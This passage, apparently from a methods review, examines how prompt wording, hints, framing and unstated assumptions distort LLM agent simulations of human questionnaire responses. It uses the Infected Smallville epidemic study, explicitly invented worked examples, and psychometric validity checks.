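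Picking the configuration that best fits some human data is therefore risky unless the researcher checks it on other data. Cummins tried this by splitting the 85 people in half. The best configuration for the first half came within 0.003 of that half's correlation, but in the second half it gave −0.02 when the true value was 0.36. With the 500 respondents in the repeat of Argyle and colleagues' test, the result fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

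Researchers can avoid picking a version for its results by listing the versions before they collect data, then either using one or reporting them all. If they use one, the result still depends on that version. Averaging over the listed versions reduces this dependence. In Cummins's first study, the average of all the configurations was a correlation of 0.21, close to the human 0.26. This is encouraging, but it is only one correlation. Schwager and colleagues also propose averaging but have not yet tested it against human answers. Averaging cancels shifts that go in different directions, but it cannot remove a bias that all the versions share, such as a tendency to give socially approved answers.

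### A worked example with four versions

Suppose a team wants to know whether the swine flu article changes disease avoidance and the wish for time alone. It has three pairs of runs, saved at the end of 14 February, and puts all 12 items of the two subscales in one request. Before collecting any answers, it declares four versions of the questionnaire:

- A: published item order, scale printed from 1 to 7, "Rate how far you agree"
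- B: as A, with the items in reverse order
- C: as A, with the scale printed from 7 to 1
- D: as A, with the instruction "Choose the number that fits you best"

Testing four versions of the questionnaire on 25 agents in two branches, with three runs of each combination, takes 600 requests and does not require running the town again. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Disease avoidance, no article | With article | Difference | Independence, no article | With article | Difference |
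|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 3.3 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 3.9 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| D | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 3.58 | 6.23 | 2.65 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 0.10 |

Disease avoidance rises by a large amount in every version. The rise varies from 2.2 to 2.9 points, so the team should report that range and not just the 2.7 from version A.

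The independence result is not robust to changes in wording. The four differences have a variance of 0.047. If the difference varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.10, as it did in the real Smallville runs, chance contributes 0.10² ÷ 3, or about 0.003. That leaves 0.043 for the wording, a standard deviation of 0.21 points, which is twice the average effect. If the team had used only version A, its three runs would have given an interval of 0.3 ± 0.25, which excludes zero, and the team would probably have reported that the epidemic made agents want more time alone.

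Most scores in version C lie closer to the middle of the scale, as they would if the model sometimes read the scale the wrong way round. Dropping the version after seeing the results would be the same kind of picking that the declared set was meant to prevent. Before collecting answers, the team could have added a few items with known answers, such as "I live with other artists" for Latoya Williams, and a rule to exclude any version in which agents often got them wrong. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses a similar comparison between factual and opinion questions to separate general sensitivity to prompts from instability that affects only opinions.

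Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. In Schwager and colleagues' data, much of the variation came from interactions between parts of the prompt, so a new instruction might change the answers only when the options are lettered. Testing every combination soon requires too many runs. A smaller design draws a random combination for each pair of runs and uses it in both branches. The differences between pairs then include the effect of wording, and the ordinary interval across runs widens to reflect it. This needs more than three pairs, but a team that follows the earlier advice on the number of runs will already have them.

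## Testing what the scenario does to the answers

In Infected Smallville, agents who had read about swine flu scored 2.74 points higher on disease avoidance than agents who had read nothing. Chance and questionnaire wording are unlikely to explain a rise that large, but the scenario could have produced it in three ways. The model may have simulated a person who has become worried about infection, as the researchers hoped. It may have picked up hints in the prompt about how the researchers expected such a person to react. Or it may have simply repeated the scenario's theme, since a prompt full of contagion leads almost automatically to agreement with "I avoid places and people that might carry diseases". All three explanations predict a high score after the article, so a researcher can tell them apart only by changing the scenario.

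### The two planning prompts

Choi and colleagues print both planning prompts. Each contains the agent's status, thoughts and plan notes, and lets the model add or drop activities, but they differ in more than the article.

| Part of the prompt | Swine flu branch | No-article branch |
|---|---|---|
| News | The article | None |
| Neighbours | The news reminded the agent that "a few neighbors had seemed unwell lately" | No mention |
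| What the model has to consider | How the news might shape thoughts, emotions, behaviour, social interactions and daily activities | How the existing notes shape tomorrow's status |
| What the model has to write | A reason, new thoughts and emotions, new plan notes and a new status | A reason and a new status |

The sentence about the neighbours turns a national news story into a local one. Choi and colleagues describe no illness among the agents, so the sentence gave each agent a memory of something that had not happened in the town. The sick neighbours came up in interviews from all three swine flu runs. Ryan Park, for instance, gave them as a reason for skipping the party, and Sam Moore said he had checked on some. The disease-avoidance subscale has an item that begins "When someone near me is sick". If the team used that item, the prompt had already told the agents that people near them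 were sick.

The swine flu prompt also gives a different kind of hint by twice mentioning social interactions, the study's main outcome. The other prompt never mentions them. A model that has to explain how an epidemic might affect someone's social interactions will seldom write that it would have no effect.

The extra writing matters most for the questionnaire. The model wrote a new note about the agent's thoughts and emotions after the news only in the swine flu branch. That note may have been among the memories in the interview prompt, alongside the record of the agent's cautious day.

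The article alone might still have produced the whole 2.74-point rise, since it describes deaths and infection by people without symptoms. But the experiment compared two packages, so it can't separate the article's effect from that of the rest of the package.

### What the diabetes article controls for

Choi and colleagues included the diabetes branch to guard against this kind of doubt. It belongs to the first run, so the fairest comparison is with that run's other two branches.

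| Subscale (first run) | Diabetes article | No article | Swine flu article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease avoidance | 3.29 | 3.43 | 6.13 |
| Affiliation: exclusion concern | 4.04 | 4.03 | 4.07 |
| Affiliation: group | 6.41 | 6.29 | 6.10 |
| Affiliation: independence | 2.99 | 3.12 | 3.41 |

Every diabetes score is within 0.14 points of its no-article counterpart. How much this rules out is unclear, because Choi and colleagues print the diabetes article but not the planning prompt that contained it. If they changed only the article, the prompt still included the instruction to consider social interactions and the sentence about unwell neighbours, and these did not raise the score by themselves. If they also removed the sentence about neighbours, the two articles came with different hints. The diabetes agents wanted to support neighbours who might be affected, which fits either version, because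 the article itself ends by mentioning "our community".

Even identical prompts would leave a gap, because the sentence about the neighbours changes its meaning with the article. An unwell neighbour is a source of infection after news of swine flu, but someone who may need help after news of diabetes. A hint about contagion can therefore affect the answers in the swine flu branch but not in the diabetes branch.

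The articles also describe threats to different people. In the swine flu article, healthy people make up nearly half of the hospital cases, whereas the diabetes article concerns people who already have the disease. A healthy 25-year-old such as Latoya Williams has reason to fear only the flu. Choi and colleagues note that human studies of disease threat often use car accidents or tornadoes for comparison. A tornado warning would work well in Smallville because it would frighten everyone and keep them indoors without any risk of contagion.

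Behaviour also differed in the diabetes branch. Its agents started a conversation in 75.1 per cent of their encounters with strangers, against 53.1 per cent in the no-article branch of the same run, and Isabella planned to use her party to raise awareness of the disease. With only one run, the difference may be chance, but an article that gives agents a topic of conversation is a poor baseline for measuring how much they talk.

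### Hints about the expected answer

Demand characteristics are cues that let participants work out what the experimenter hopes to find, and that then change how they behave. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists minimizing them among the principles of human experiments that researchers should carry over to models.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) reports an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers. Six recent models read each simulation's instructions and tried to name the purpose of the study. They were right in 65.2 per cent of cases, and they judged that 50.6 per cent of the instructions steered agents towards a result. Both figures need some discounting. A model that can name the purpose when asked does not necessarily act on it, and the models' verdicts on steering agreed only moderately with a human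 reader's (average kappa 0.49). The models tended to count ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

The stronger evidence comes from experiments that Zhou and colleagues reran with the hints removed. In a simulation of how fake news spreads, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. With that instruction, 56 per cent of agents ended up believing the false story, compared with 33 per cent without it. The team also reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, to check whether any edit of similar size would have had the same effect, and a gap of 16 percentage points remained between the two versions.

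In another simulation, agents in groups of three adjusted their friendships and enmities. The psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory predicts that such groups settle into patterns in which, for example, two friends share an enemy. When the prompt listed who liked whom, 61 per cent of the groups ended up balanced, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34 per cent. That version also gave them less information, so the fall may not be entirely due to less recognition of the theory. One of the five experiments, on how social networks grow, gave similar results after the redesign.

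An instruction to show confirmation bias is much blunter than the remark about Smallville's neighbours, so we can't tell from these results how much of the 2.74 points came from hints. But the results make it unsafe to assume that the share was negligible.

### What the model assumes about everything else

Even with every hint removed, the two branches would still differ in unintended ways, because a model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this problem when simulating how price affects demand. If a real experiment doubles the usual price of a bottle of cola, the shopper, the shop and the rival brands stay the same. Given the doubled price in a prompt, a model may answer as a different shopper in a different place, because it has learned from text in which high prices go with airports, shortages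 and better brands. Gui and Toubia compared simulations with a real experiment on 40 products and found that these unstated changes could lead to implausible estimates of demand.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, extend the argument to the simulated person. Their example is a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health-coaching programs. If the coach uses technical language about training, the model may continue the conversation as a serious athlete. If the coach speaks in general terms, it may continue as someone who seldom exercises. The average answer in condition a is then

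average(a) = Σ answer(x, a) × P(x | persona, a), summed over every kind of person x who fits the persona

In a randomised experiment, the last term would be P(x | persona), because the condition can't change who the participants are, whereas in the simulation it can.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persona doesn't specify the agent's health, so the model may answer as a robust person or a frail one. Reading a newspaper article raises the robust person's disease-avoidance score from 3 to 5 and the frail person's from 5 to 6.5. If the model is equally likely to answer as either person with or without the article, the average rises from 4 to 5.75, an effect of 1.75 points. If the article instead makes the model answer as the frail person 80 per cent of the time, the second average becomes 6.2 and the apparent effect is 2.2. The extra 0.45 points arise because the article changed which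 person the model was simulating, which an article can't do to a real respondent.

Infected Smallville is better controlled than most simulations because both branches inherit the same personas and the same memories of 13 February. But the article clearly led the model to add many details that were not in the text. Agents reported wearing masks, carrying sanitiser and keeping their distance. Latoya went to a community meeting on public health, and in one run Isabella planned a visit to a health clinic. Some of these details may reflect Covid-19 more than swine flu.

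Not all such additions are errors. A human reader would also imagine more than the article contains, and those beliefs are part of how news affects people. The trouble starts when the model changes facts that were settled before the agent opened the newspaper, such as whether she has asthma. Lin and colleagues propose testing for this with negative control outcomes, which are questions whose answers the treatment cannot affect. The researcher asks them in both branches and calculates

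distance = ½ × Σ |P(answer | article) − P(answer | no article)|

Suppose Latoya says she has a lung condition in 10 of 100 repeated draws without the article and in 25 of 100 with it. The distance between the two sets of answers is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. Chance alone would produce about 0.03 with that many draws, so the article has changed who Latoya is. Lin and colleagues found shifts of this kind in several major model families. However, the test detects only changes that its questions cover. Asking about her siblings could show no shift even if her imagined health changed a great deal.

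### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to state the missing facts in both branches, but Gui and Toubia point out that a fact becomes artificially prominent once it is in the prompt, a distortion that *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls focalism. If the researcher adds "Latoya has no chronic illness" to both branches, her health can no longer vary, but the no-article branch now mentions illness. It is also impossible to list every fact that matters.

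Lin and colleagues add facts more selectively. They ask the simulated person about an unstated attribute after each version of the scenario, pool the answers with equal weight, draw one at random and write it into the persona for both versions. This preserves variation across the population while keeping each person the same in both versions. Adding attributes closely related to the treatment and the outcome reduced the bias substantially. Adding loosely related ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

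Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model the experimental design, which they call unblinding. The prompt states what the experimenter varies, so the model does not have to infer a reason for the high price. This improved the results for every model they tested. But unblinding is hard to reconcile with the advice of Zhou and colleagues, who want agents not to know the hypothesis, and *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that it may alter the psychological process under study.

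Whether to tell the agent that its scenario was randomly assigned probably depends on the outcome being studied. A shopper who knows that an experimenter picked the price at random can still decide whether to buy, but an agent who learns that an experimenter assigned an epidemic story at random also learns that the story may be untrue and that its reaction is being studied. For disease avoidance, unblinding therefore works better as an extra check than as the main design.

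### Framing effects in economic games

Economic games are a simpler setting for testing how models react to a changed scenario, because researchers have already established how people react. In a dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give another, who has no say. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, ran 10,000 games with each of ten models, choosing the persona and framing at random for each game. The results can be compared with those of human studies.

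| Change in the scenario | Usual human reaction | Models with the human reaction | No significant effect | Opposite reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient is a friend | Give more | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| The players will meet afterwards | Give more | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Taking money is also possible | Give less | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| More money is at stake | Give a smaller share | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Changing the social situation moved most models in the same direction as people, and moved none significantly in the opposite direction. Changing an amount of money had no consistent effect. GPT-4o, the only closed model in the set, matched human behaviour on two of the 14 personal and situational factors that Ma examined.

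All ten models are now old, but framing still affects newer ones, by very different amounts. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The researchers kept these payoffs the same but described the choices in neutral terms, in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or in terms of risk. When two agents played each other, cooperation differed across the descriptions by up to 19.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 9.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (not statistically significant), 8.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

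People may well cooperate more when the alternative has an unpleasant name, so an agent's answers can reasonably depend on framing. This becomes a problem when a researcher attributes the whole difference in answers to the situation and ignores the effect of the wording.

### Small changes in a group of agents

Changes that should not matter had larger effects. Ye and colleagues wrote the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise the payoff, as a plain paragraph and as a descriptive list. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list. The largest gap between the persona formats they tried was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

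They then measured how much of this sensitivity comes from interaction. Each model also played against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. Against these strategies, the change from paragraph to list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 when two agents played each other. The shift was also larger between two agents for Claude and Gemini, but about 9 points smaller for DeepSeek. Interaction can amplify the shift in this game because one agent's defection gives the other a reason to defect in the next round. In Smallville, a slight difference between planning prompts could spread similarly by changing a single decision, such as whether Isabella postpones the party.

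A team can also miss an effect by measuring the wrong outcome. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, rewriting the personas from bullet points to prose left GPT-5.2's choice of action (post, repost, reply or stay silent) the same in 99.7 per cent of cases. But the agents chose the same person to respond to in only 55.1 per cent, and the network that formed with the prose personas was less divided by opinion.

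Audits of this kind can also give conflicting results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, used a version of the same social network, also with 30 runs per condition. It reported that showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened the divisions, and that making agents active more often had no significant effect. The later paper reports the reverse on both counts. The two analyses differ in their statistics and possibly in their settings, so a single audit is a weak basis for calling a choice harmless.

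The earlier paper also makes a distinction that is useful for Smallville, between changes that are relevant to a claim and changes that are not. A relevant change alters the social situation the claim is about, so a different result shows the limits of the claim. A different result after an irrelevant change means that the finding depends on how someone built the simulation. If the claim is that news of an outbreak makes people less sociable, the severity of the outbreak is relevant and the layout of the persona is not. The unwell neighbours are a separate cue that the claim does not mention, so the result should hold without them.

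### A design that separates the explanations

A better version of the experiment starts with the same planning prompt for every branch. The agent reads an article, and the model revises the agent's thoughts, plans and status. The prompt doesn't mention neighbours or social interactions, so only the article differs between branches. Two more branches put these hints back, with the remark about the neighbours reworded to fit after any article. The scores below are invented.

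| Branch | Article | Hints | Disease avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New opening hours at the library | No | 3.5 |
| B | Type 2 diabetes | No | 3.4 |
| C | A history of the 1918 influenza epidemic | No | 4.3 |
| D | Swine flu, on another continent | No | 4.4 |
| E | Swine flu, elsewhere in the country | No | 5.0 |
| F | Swine flu, in the agents' own community | No | 5.6 |
| G | As F | Yes | 6.2 |
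| H | As A | Yes | 4.2 |

Under the worry explanation, the score should rise from D to F as the outbreak comes closer, and stay near A after the diabetes article. Under the echo explanation, it should also be high in C and D, which share F's vocabulary of contagion but describe no danger to the agents. The history article might make human readers a little more cautious too, so only a large rise in C would suggest echoing. If hints matter, the score should be higher in G than in F, and higher in H than in A.

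Each run simulates 13 February once, saves the town and copies it eight times. The agents answer the questionnaire as soon as they have read their article and revised their plans, so the team doesn't have to simulate 14 February to test the scale. The team could continue branches A, F and G through 14 February for the behavioural measures.

The questionnaire should include subscales that the epidemic scenario should not affect. Status is a good choice, because an epidemic has little to do with whether others respect one's rank. Self-protection is more revealing. Its sample item is about protecting oneself from dangerous people, so fear of infection should not raise its scores, but general alarm or shared words such as "protect" would. With disease avoidance and group affiliation, the questionnaire would have four subscales and 24 items. The team should also add a few negative control questions,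 such as whether the agent had a chest infection in the past five years.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends crossing the real treatment with variations that should not matter. The team can write ten paraphrases of each article, use a new one in every run, and calculate the number of runs with the half-width formula used earlier. In the three real pairs of runs, the disease-avoidance difference had a standard deviation of 0.11 points. Doubling this for safety gives about 0.2, and adding an assumed 0.3 for the wording of the articles gives a total standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36.

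| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval for one contrast |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.17 |

Three runs would confirm a rise of 2.7 points but could not detect a hint effect of 0.6. Ten runs would detect it and require 10 × 8 × 25 = 2,000 completed questionnaires, or 48,000 requests if each request contains one item.

In the invented results, G minus A is 2.7 points, about the size of the published effect. Removing the hints lowers it by 0.6. The history article, which describes contagion but no present danger, accounts for another 0.8. The remaining 1.3 points, the difference between F and C, depend on the outbreak being current and close, and best fit the worry explanation. The score for an outbreak on another continent is only 0.1 above that for the history article, a difference too small to detect with ten runs.

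Branch H helps show whether the hints need news of an outbreak to work, which the real diabetes branch left open. Hints add 0.7 points after the library article and 0.6 after the swine flu article, so they seem to work the same way whatever the news. If they worked only with an outbreak, H would have matched A while G still exceeded F, and a diabetes branch with the same hints would have missed their effect.

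The team should name F minus A as the main result before it collects any answers, since eight branches allow 28 pairwise comparisons. It should also have someone outside the project read the planning prompt and guess the hypothesis. A model can do this cheaply, but it should not be the only reader, because Zhou and colleagues found moderate agreement. The team could also add a branch that reverses the hint by remarking that everyone in town has seemed well lately. If that sentence lowers the score about as much as the original raises it, the agents are responding to single sentences much as the fake-news agents did.

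Finally, the team should repeat branches A, F and G with a model from another developer, which would add three-eighths to the cost of the questionnaires. Because models differed so much in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a hint that is harmless with one model may account for much of the effect with another.

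## Checking that the scale measures in agents what it measures in people

A team that ran the eight branches above might find that the swine flu article alone, with no hints, raises the disease-avoidance score by about two points. This would show that the article changes the score, but not that the score measures the same thing in agents as in people, because all the evidence behind the FSMI comes from human respondents. According to *From Prompts to Constructs*, validity belongs to an interpretation of scores and not to the questionnaire itself, so a new kind of respondent requires new evidence. The review also cites a stricter condition, under which a measure is valid only if the respondent has the attribute and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score.

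Nobody has shown that an agent has a motive to avoid infection, so no agent study can yet meet the strict condition. A researcher who uses agents as stand-ins for people can ask for something weaker, which is that their scores behave as human scores do. Psychologists have standard checks for this:

| Check | Procedure | Result to expect if agents resemble people |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the k item variances ÷ variance of the total) | About the same α as in people |
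| Factor structure | Find the few hidden variables that best account for the correlations among all items | The items form the same groups |
| Measurement invariance | Fit one model to both groups and force more and more of its parameters to be equal | The fit hardly worsens |
| Related scales | Correlate the score with scales of similar and different motives | The same pattern of high and low correlations |
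| Behaviour | Correlate the score with what the respondent later does | A correlation like the human one |

Each check relies on differences between respondents, so the researcher has to decide who the respondents are. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) treat each model as one individual and leave out alpha and factor analysis because they see no agreed way to sample models. For agents that stand in for people, a set of personas is the natural sample, although the results depend on which personas the researcher picks.

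The sample also has to be large. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) cites guidelines that recommend ten respondents per item, or about 300 in all. Smallville has 25 agents, and they influence one another. It is more practical to check the scale beforehand on several hundred personas that never interact, and to use the town only for the experiment.

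### Consistency and similar wording

Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of internal consistency. If the items vary independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, the total varies more and alpha approaches 1. In this invented example, five agents rate one disease-avoidance item, two paraphrases of it, and two items about other precautions:

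| Agent | I avoid places and people that might carry diseases | First paraphrase | Second paraphrase | I wash my hands after shaking hands | I never drink from a friend's glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

For the original item and its paraphrases, the item variances add up to 8.2 and the variance of the total is 24.2, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 8.2 ÷ 24.2) = 0.99. For the original item and the two other precautions, the figures are 6.5 and 13.2, and alpha is 0.76. The first set has a higher alpha because its three items are one question in different words, so the answers can't show whether agents who avoid crowds take any other precaution.

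Language models easily give consistent answers to items on the same subscale, because related wording draws related answers and a model may also reuse ratings already in its context. An alpha well above the human one is therefore a warning sign. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found such values in *Probable but Not Valid*, an October 2026 sequel to their audit of 37 models. They had 47 text-generating models answer the audit's questionnaire as if they were 100 of the Lithuanian employees who took part in it. The typical subscale had an alpha of 0.81 among the employees and 0.88 in the median model. The average correlation between two items was 0.22 among the employees and 0.36 in the median model.

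Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest why the models overstate the correlations between items. In human data, two items correlate largely because people differ in ways that a profile of job, age and education does not record. A model given only the profile has to invent these differences, and most models exaggerate them.

The sequel also covers 14 decision models, a class introduced in autumn 2026 that returns a probability for every point of a rating scale and writes no text. They produce a separate distribution for each item and have no earlier ratings to copy. Their median correlation between items was 0.28, closer to the human figure. That fits the idea that copying inflates consistency, but the two kinds of model also received differently written prompts, which may explain some or all of the difference.

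### Agreeing with everything

A tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, which psychologists call acquiescence, shows up when a scale mixes forward and backward items. The researcher puts the raw ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, before any reversal, and calculates

acquiescence = (mean of forward items + mean of backward items) ÷ 2 − 0.5

On a seven-point scale, a rating of 6 becomes 0.83 and a rating of 2 becomes 0.17. An agent that gives 6 to the forward items and 2 to the backward ones is consistent and scores 0, while an agent that gives 6 to every item scores 0.33.

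By this index, the median text-generating model in the sequel was only 0.21 human standard deviations more acquiescent than the employees, because two larger differences nearly cancelled. The median model agreed with forward items less than people did, by 1.20 standard deviations, and with backward items more, by 1.40. Models also chose the midpoint for 38 per cent of their answers, against 21 per cent for people, and an end of the scale for 3 per cent, against 27 per cent. This pattern is better described as a tendency to answer near the middle of the scale than as a tendency to agree with everything.

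Several decision models had more trouble with the backward items. Employees gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 1.86 out of 5, while Microsoft-Decision-1 gave it 3.86, as if the statement were favourable. On the FSMI, one mistake of this kind (answering 6 on a backward item where 2 would be consistent) would lower a six-item subscale score by 0.67 points.

Researchers can also make mistakes in scoring reverse-worded items. In their first audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reversed the employees' answers to 13 of these items but not the models' answers. They corrected this in their follow-up, which changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion. A full profile still helps about as much as before, with a median gain of 0.16.

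### Do the items form the same groups?

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that would account for the correlations among the items. An item's loading on a factor is the strength of its link to it. If the FSMI works in agents as in people, the six group-affiliation items should load on one factor and the six disease-avoidance items on another. To compare the loadings from two groups of respondents, a and b, researchers often use Tucker's coefficient

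φ = Σab ÷ √(Σa² × Σb²)

which is 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional. By convention, 0.85 is the lowest value that counts as a fair match.

In the follow-up study, the median text-generating model reached a φ of 0.82 when compared with the 263 employees. The 100 employees whose profiles the models used reached 0.97, partly because they were among the 263. A single general factor accounted for too much of the variance in the models' answers, with a share of 49 per cent in the median model and 28 per cent among the employees. A model can also match the strength of the correlations between items but group the items wrongly. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini had an average correlation between items of 0.23, almost exactly the human value, but a φ of only 0.69.

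In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) examined relations between whole traits, using a questionnaire with two items for each of the Big Five. They compared 111 Italian students with two samples of 150 answers from GPT-4 Turbo. In the first sample the model answered as an Italian university student, and in the second as students with a stated age, sex, subject, housing and job. Items typically had standard deviations above 1.2 among the real students. Answers varied much less in the first GPT-4 Turbo sample. They varied more in the second, but still less than among the students.

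Personas did not restore the human pattern of correlations between the five traits. Similarity to that pattern was 0.37 without personas and 0.08 with them. Carpi and De Vincenzo suspect that each added fact cues its own stereotype, one trait at a time, so the answers become more varied without becoming coherent. Each similarity figure rests on only ten correlations, so the difference between them could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for both figures being well below 1, though they come from GPT-4 Turbo, an old model.

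Questionnaires on unrelated subjects can also share a factor. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request and with no persona. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for components shared across the questionnaires. The largest component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance and the next for 12.0 per cent. Questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness, need for closure and giving a good impression each correlated above 0.9 with the largest component.

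To interpret the component, three psychology students rated 289 items without seeing any model's answers. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life (r = 0.23) and less with items that make the respondent look good (r = −0.39). So a model's score on a mindfulness scale, for example, partly reflects how readily it claims to have feelings at all. The ratings explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences between items, so most of the component remains unexplained.

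This problem matters less for agents that play people. When Plisiecki and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between the models' answers fell by about 61 per cent. The reduction may come partly from the instruction itself, since asking for a typical person invites typical answers. On the FSMI, the problem probably affects items about hurt feelings most, such as "I would be extremely hurt if a friend excluded me", and a model that drifts out of character would distort its answers to those items first.

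The same data happen to allow a test of repeatability, because three items appeared twice within a questionnaire, with identical prompts, at a temperature of 1. The two answers matched in 98 of 139 pairs (70.5 per cent) and correlated at only 0.55. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale, and the models' averages over those items correlated at 0.915 between the two appearances. The within-questionnaire figures rest on only three items, but the difference is what one would expect if single answers are noisy and averages are not.

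### Measurement invariance

A factor model writes each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + residual

where the trait is the respondent's position on the hidden variable, and the intercept is the answer expected from someone at its zero point. To test whether the scale works alike in people and agents, researchers fit the model to both groups and add constraints in four steps:

- configural: the same items belong to the same factors;
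- metric: the loadings are equal;
- scalar: the intercepts are equal too;
- residual: the leftover variances are equal too.

A step usually passes if the comparative fit index (CFI) falls by no more than 0.010. A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0.90 is acceptable. The scale must pass the scalar step before the average agent can be compared with the average person. If the scale fails that step, a score of 6.1 on the group subscale could represent a different strength of the wish to belong in agents than in people.

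The most favourable evidence for simulated respondents comes from Cipriani and colleagues, who ran four preregistered studies, each with about 300 UK respondents and 300 simulated ones. In one request, they gave GPT-4o mini an age, a gender, an ethnicity and the whole scale, and they averaged the answers over three wordings of the prompt. The first two studies used existing scales. For the other two, they chose the items and subscales of a new scale from simulated answers alone before recruiting people.

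| Scale | Items | Same factors | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change (existing) | 15 | No | No | No |
| Confidence with computers (existing) | 25 | Yes | Partly | No |
| Shame and guilt about using AI (new) | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anxiety about AI (new) | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two new scales are a real success, because a structure drawn from simulated answers could have failed to fit people's answers. It fit people who had never seen the items, with a CFI of 0.963 for the shame scale and 0.943 for the anxiety scale. The shame scale's pass for equal intercepts is generous, though, because the CFI fell by 0.011. Cipriani and colleagues think the structure fit because a model reads items in a standard way, less affected by the quirks of one sample. A less flattering possible explanation is that models tend to group items that are close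 in meaning, and people group such items too. On either explanation, simulated answers look useful for sorting draft items before a pilot study.

The residual step failed in all four studies, as did every test of whether scores varied as much among simulated respondents as among real ones. In the computer study, each simulated respondent had the age and gender of one real person, so the researchers could compare their scores. Scores on the same subscale correlated at 0.20 to 0.34. However, the simulated score for communicating online correlated at 0.30 with the real score for communicating and at 0.35 with the real score for solving problems. The correlations evidently came from a general confidence linked to age and gender, not from anything specific to the subscale.

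Scores can still be biased after the scale passes the scalar step, because the test detects only items that shift unevenly. If a tendency to give socially approved answers raised all six group-affiliation items alike, the rise would look like a stronger wish to belong.

Invariance between experimental conditions matters too. Agents that haven't read the article may take "When someone near me is sick" to mean a neighbour with a cold, while those that have read it may think of a case of swine flu. Several hundred separate personas, half of whom read the article, would be enough to test whether the disease-avoidance items have the same loadings and intercepts in both conditions.

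### Relations with other scales

Scales that measure related traits should correlate, and Jung and colleagues found that they do in models. They gave 17 models a sexism scale, a racism scale and a questionnaire on moral values, and calculated rank correlations across models. Sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, respect for authority and the protective kind of sexism at 0.43, and concern for fairness and hostile sexism at −0.37. All three correlations have the sign that theory and human studies predict.

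Agents' answers can reproduce the direction of a correlation but get its strength wrong. When gpt-5.4-mini answered as Lithuanian employees, attitudes to change and job performance correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.37 in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested for mediation, in which one variable affects a second by way of a third, using seven sets of three scores that showed no mediation in the employees' data. The median text-generating model's answers showed it in two of the seven sets, and gpt-5.4-mini's in six. A psychologist testing a theory on these synthetic respondents would have found support for mechanisms that are absent from the human data.

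### Self-reports and conduct

Jung and colleagues then compared each test with a task that should reveal the same trait. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to large US cities. For moral values, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas. The correlations between test and task were weakly positive or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism scale but steer Black users more towards poorer areas.

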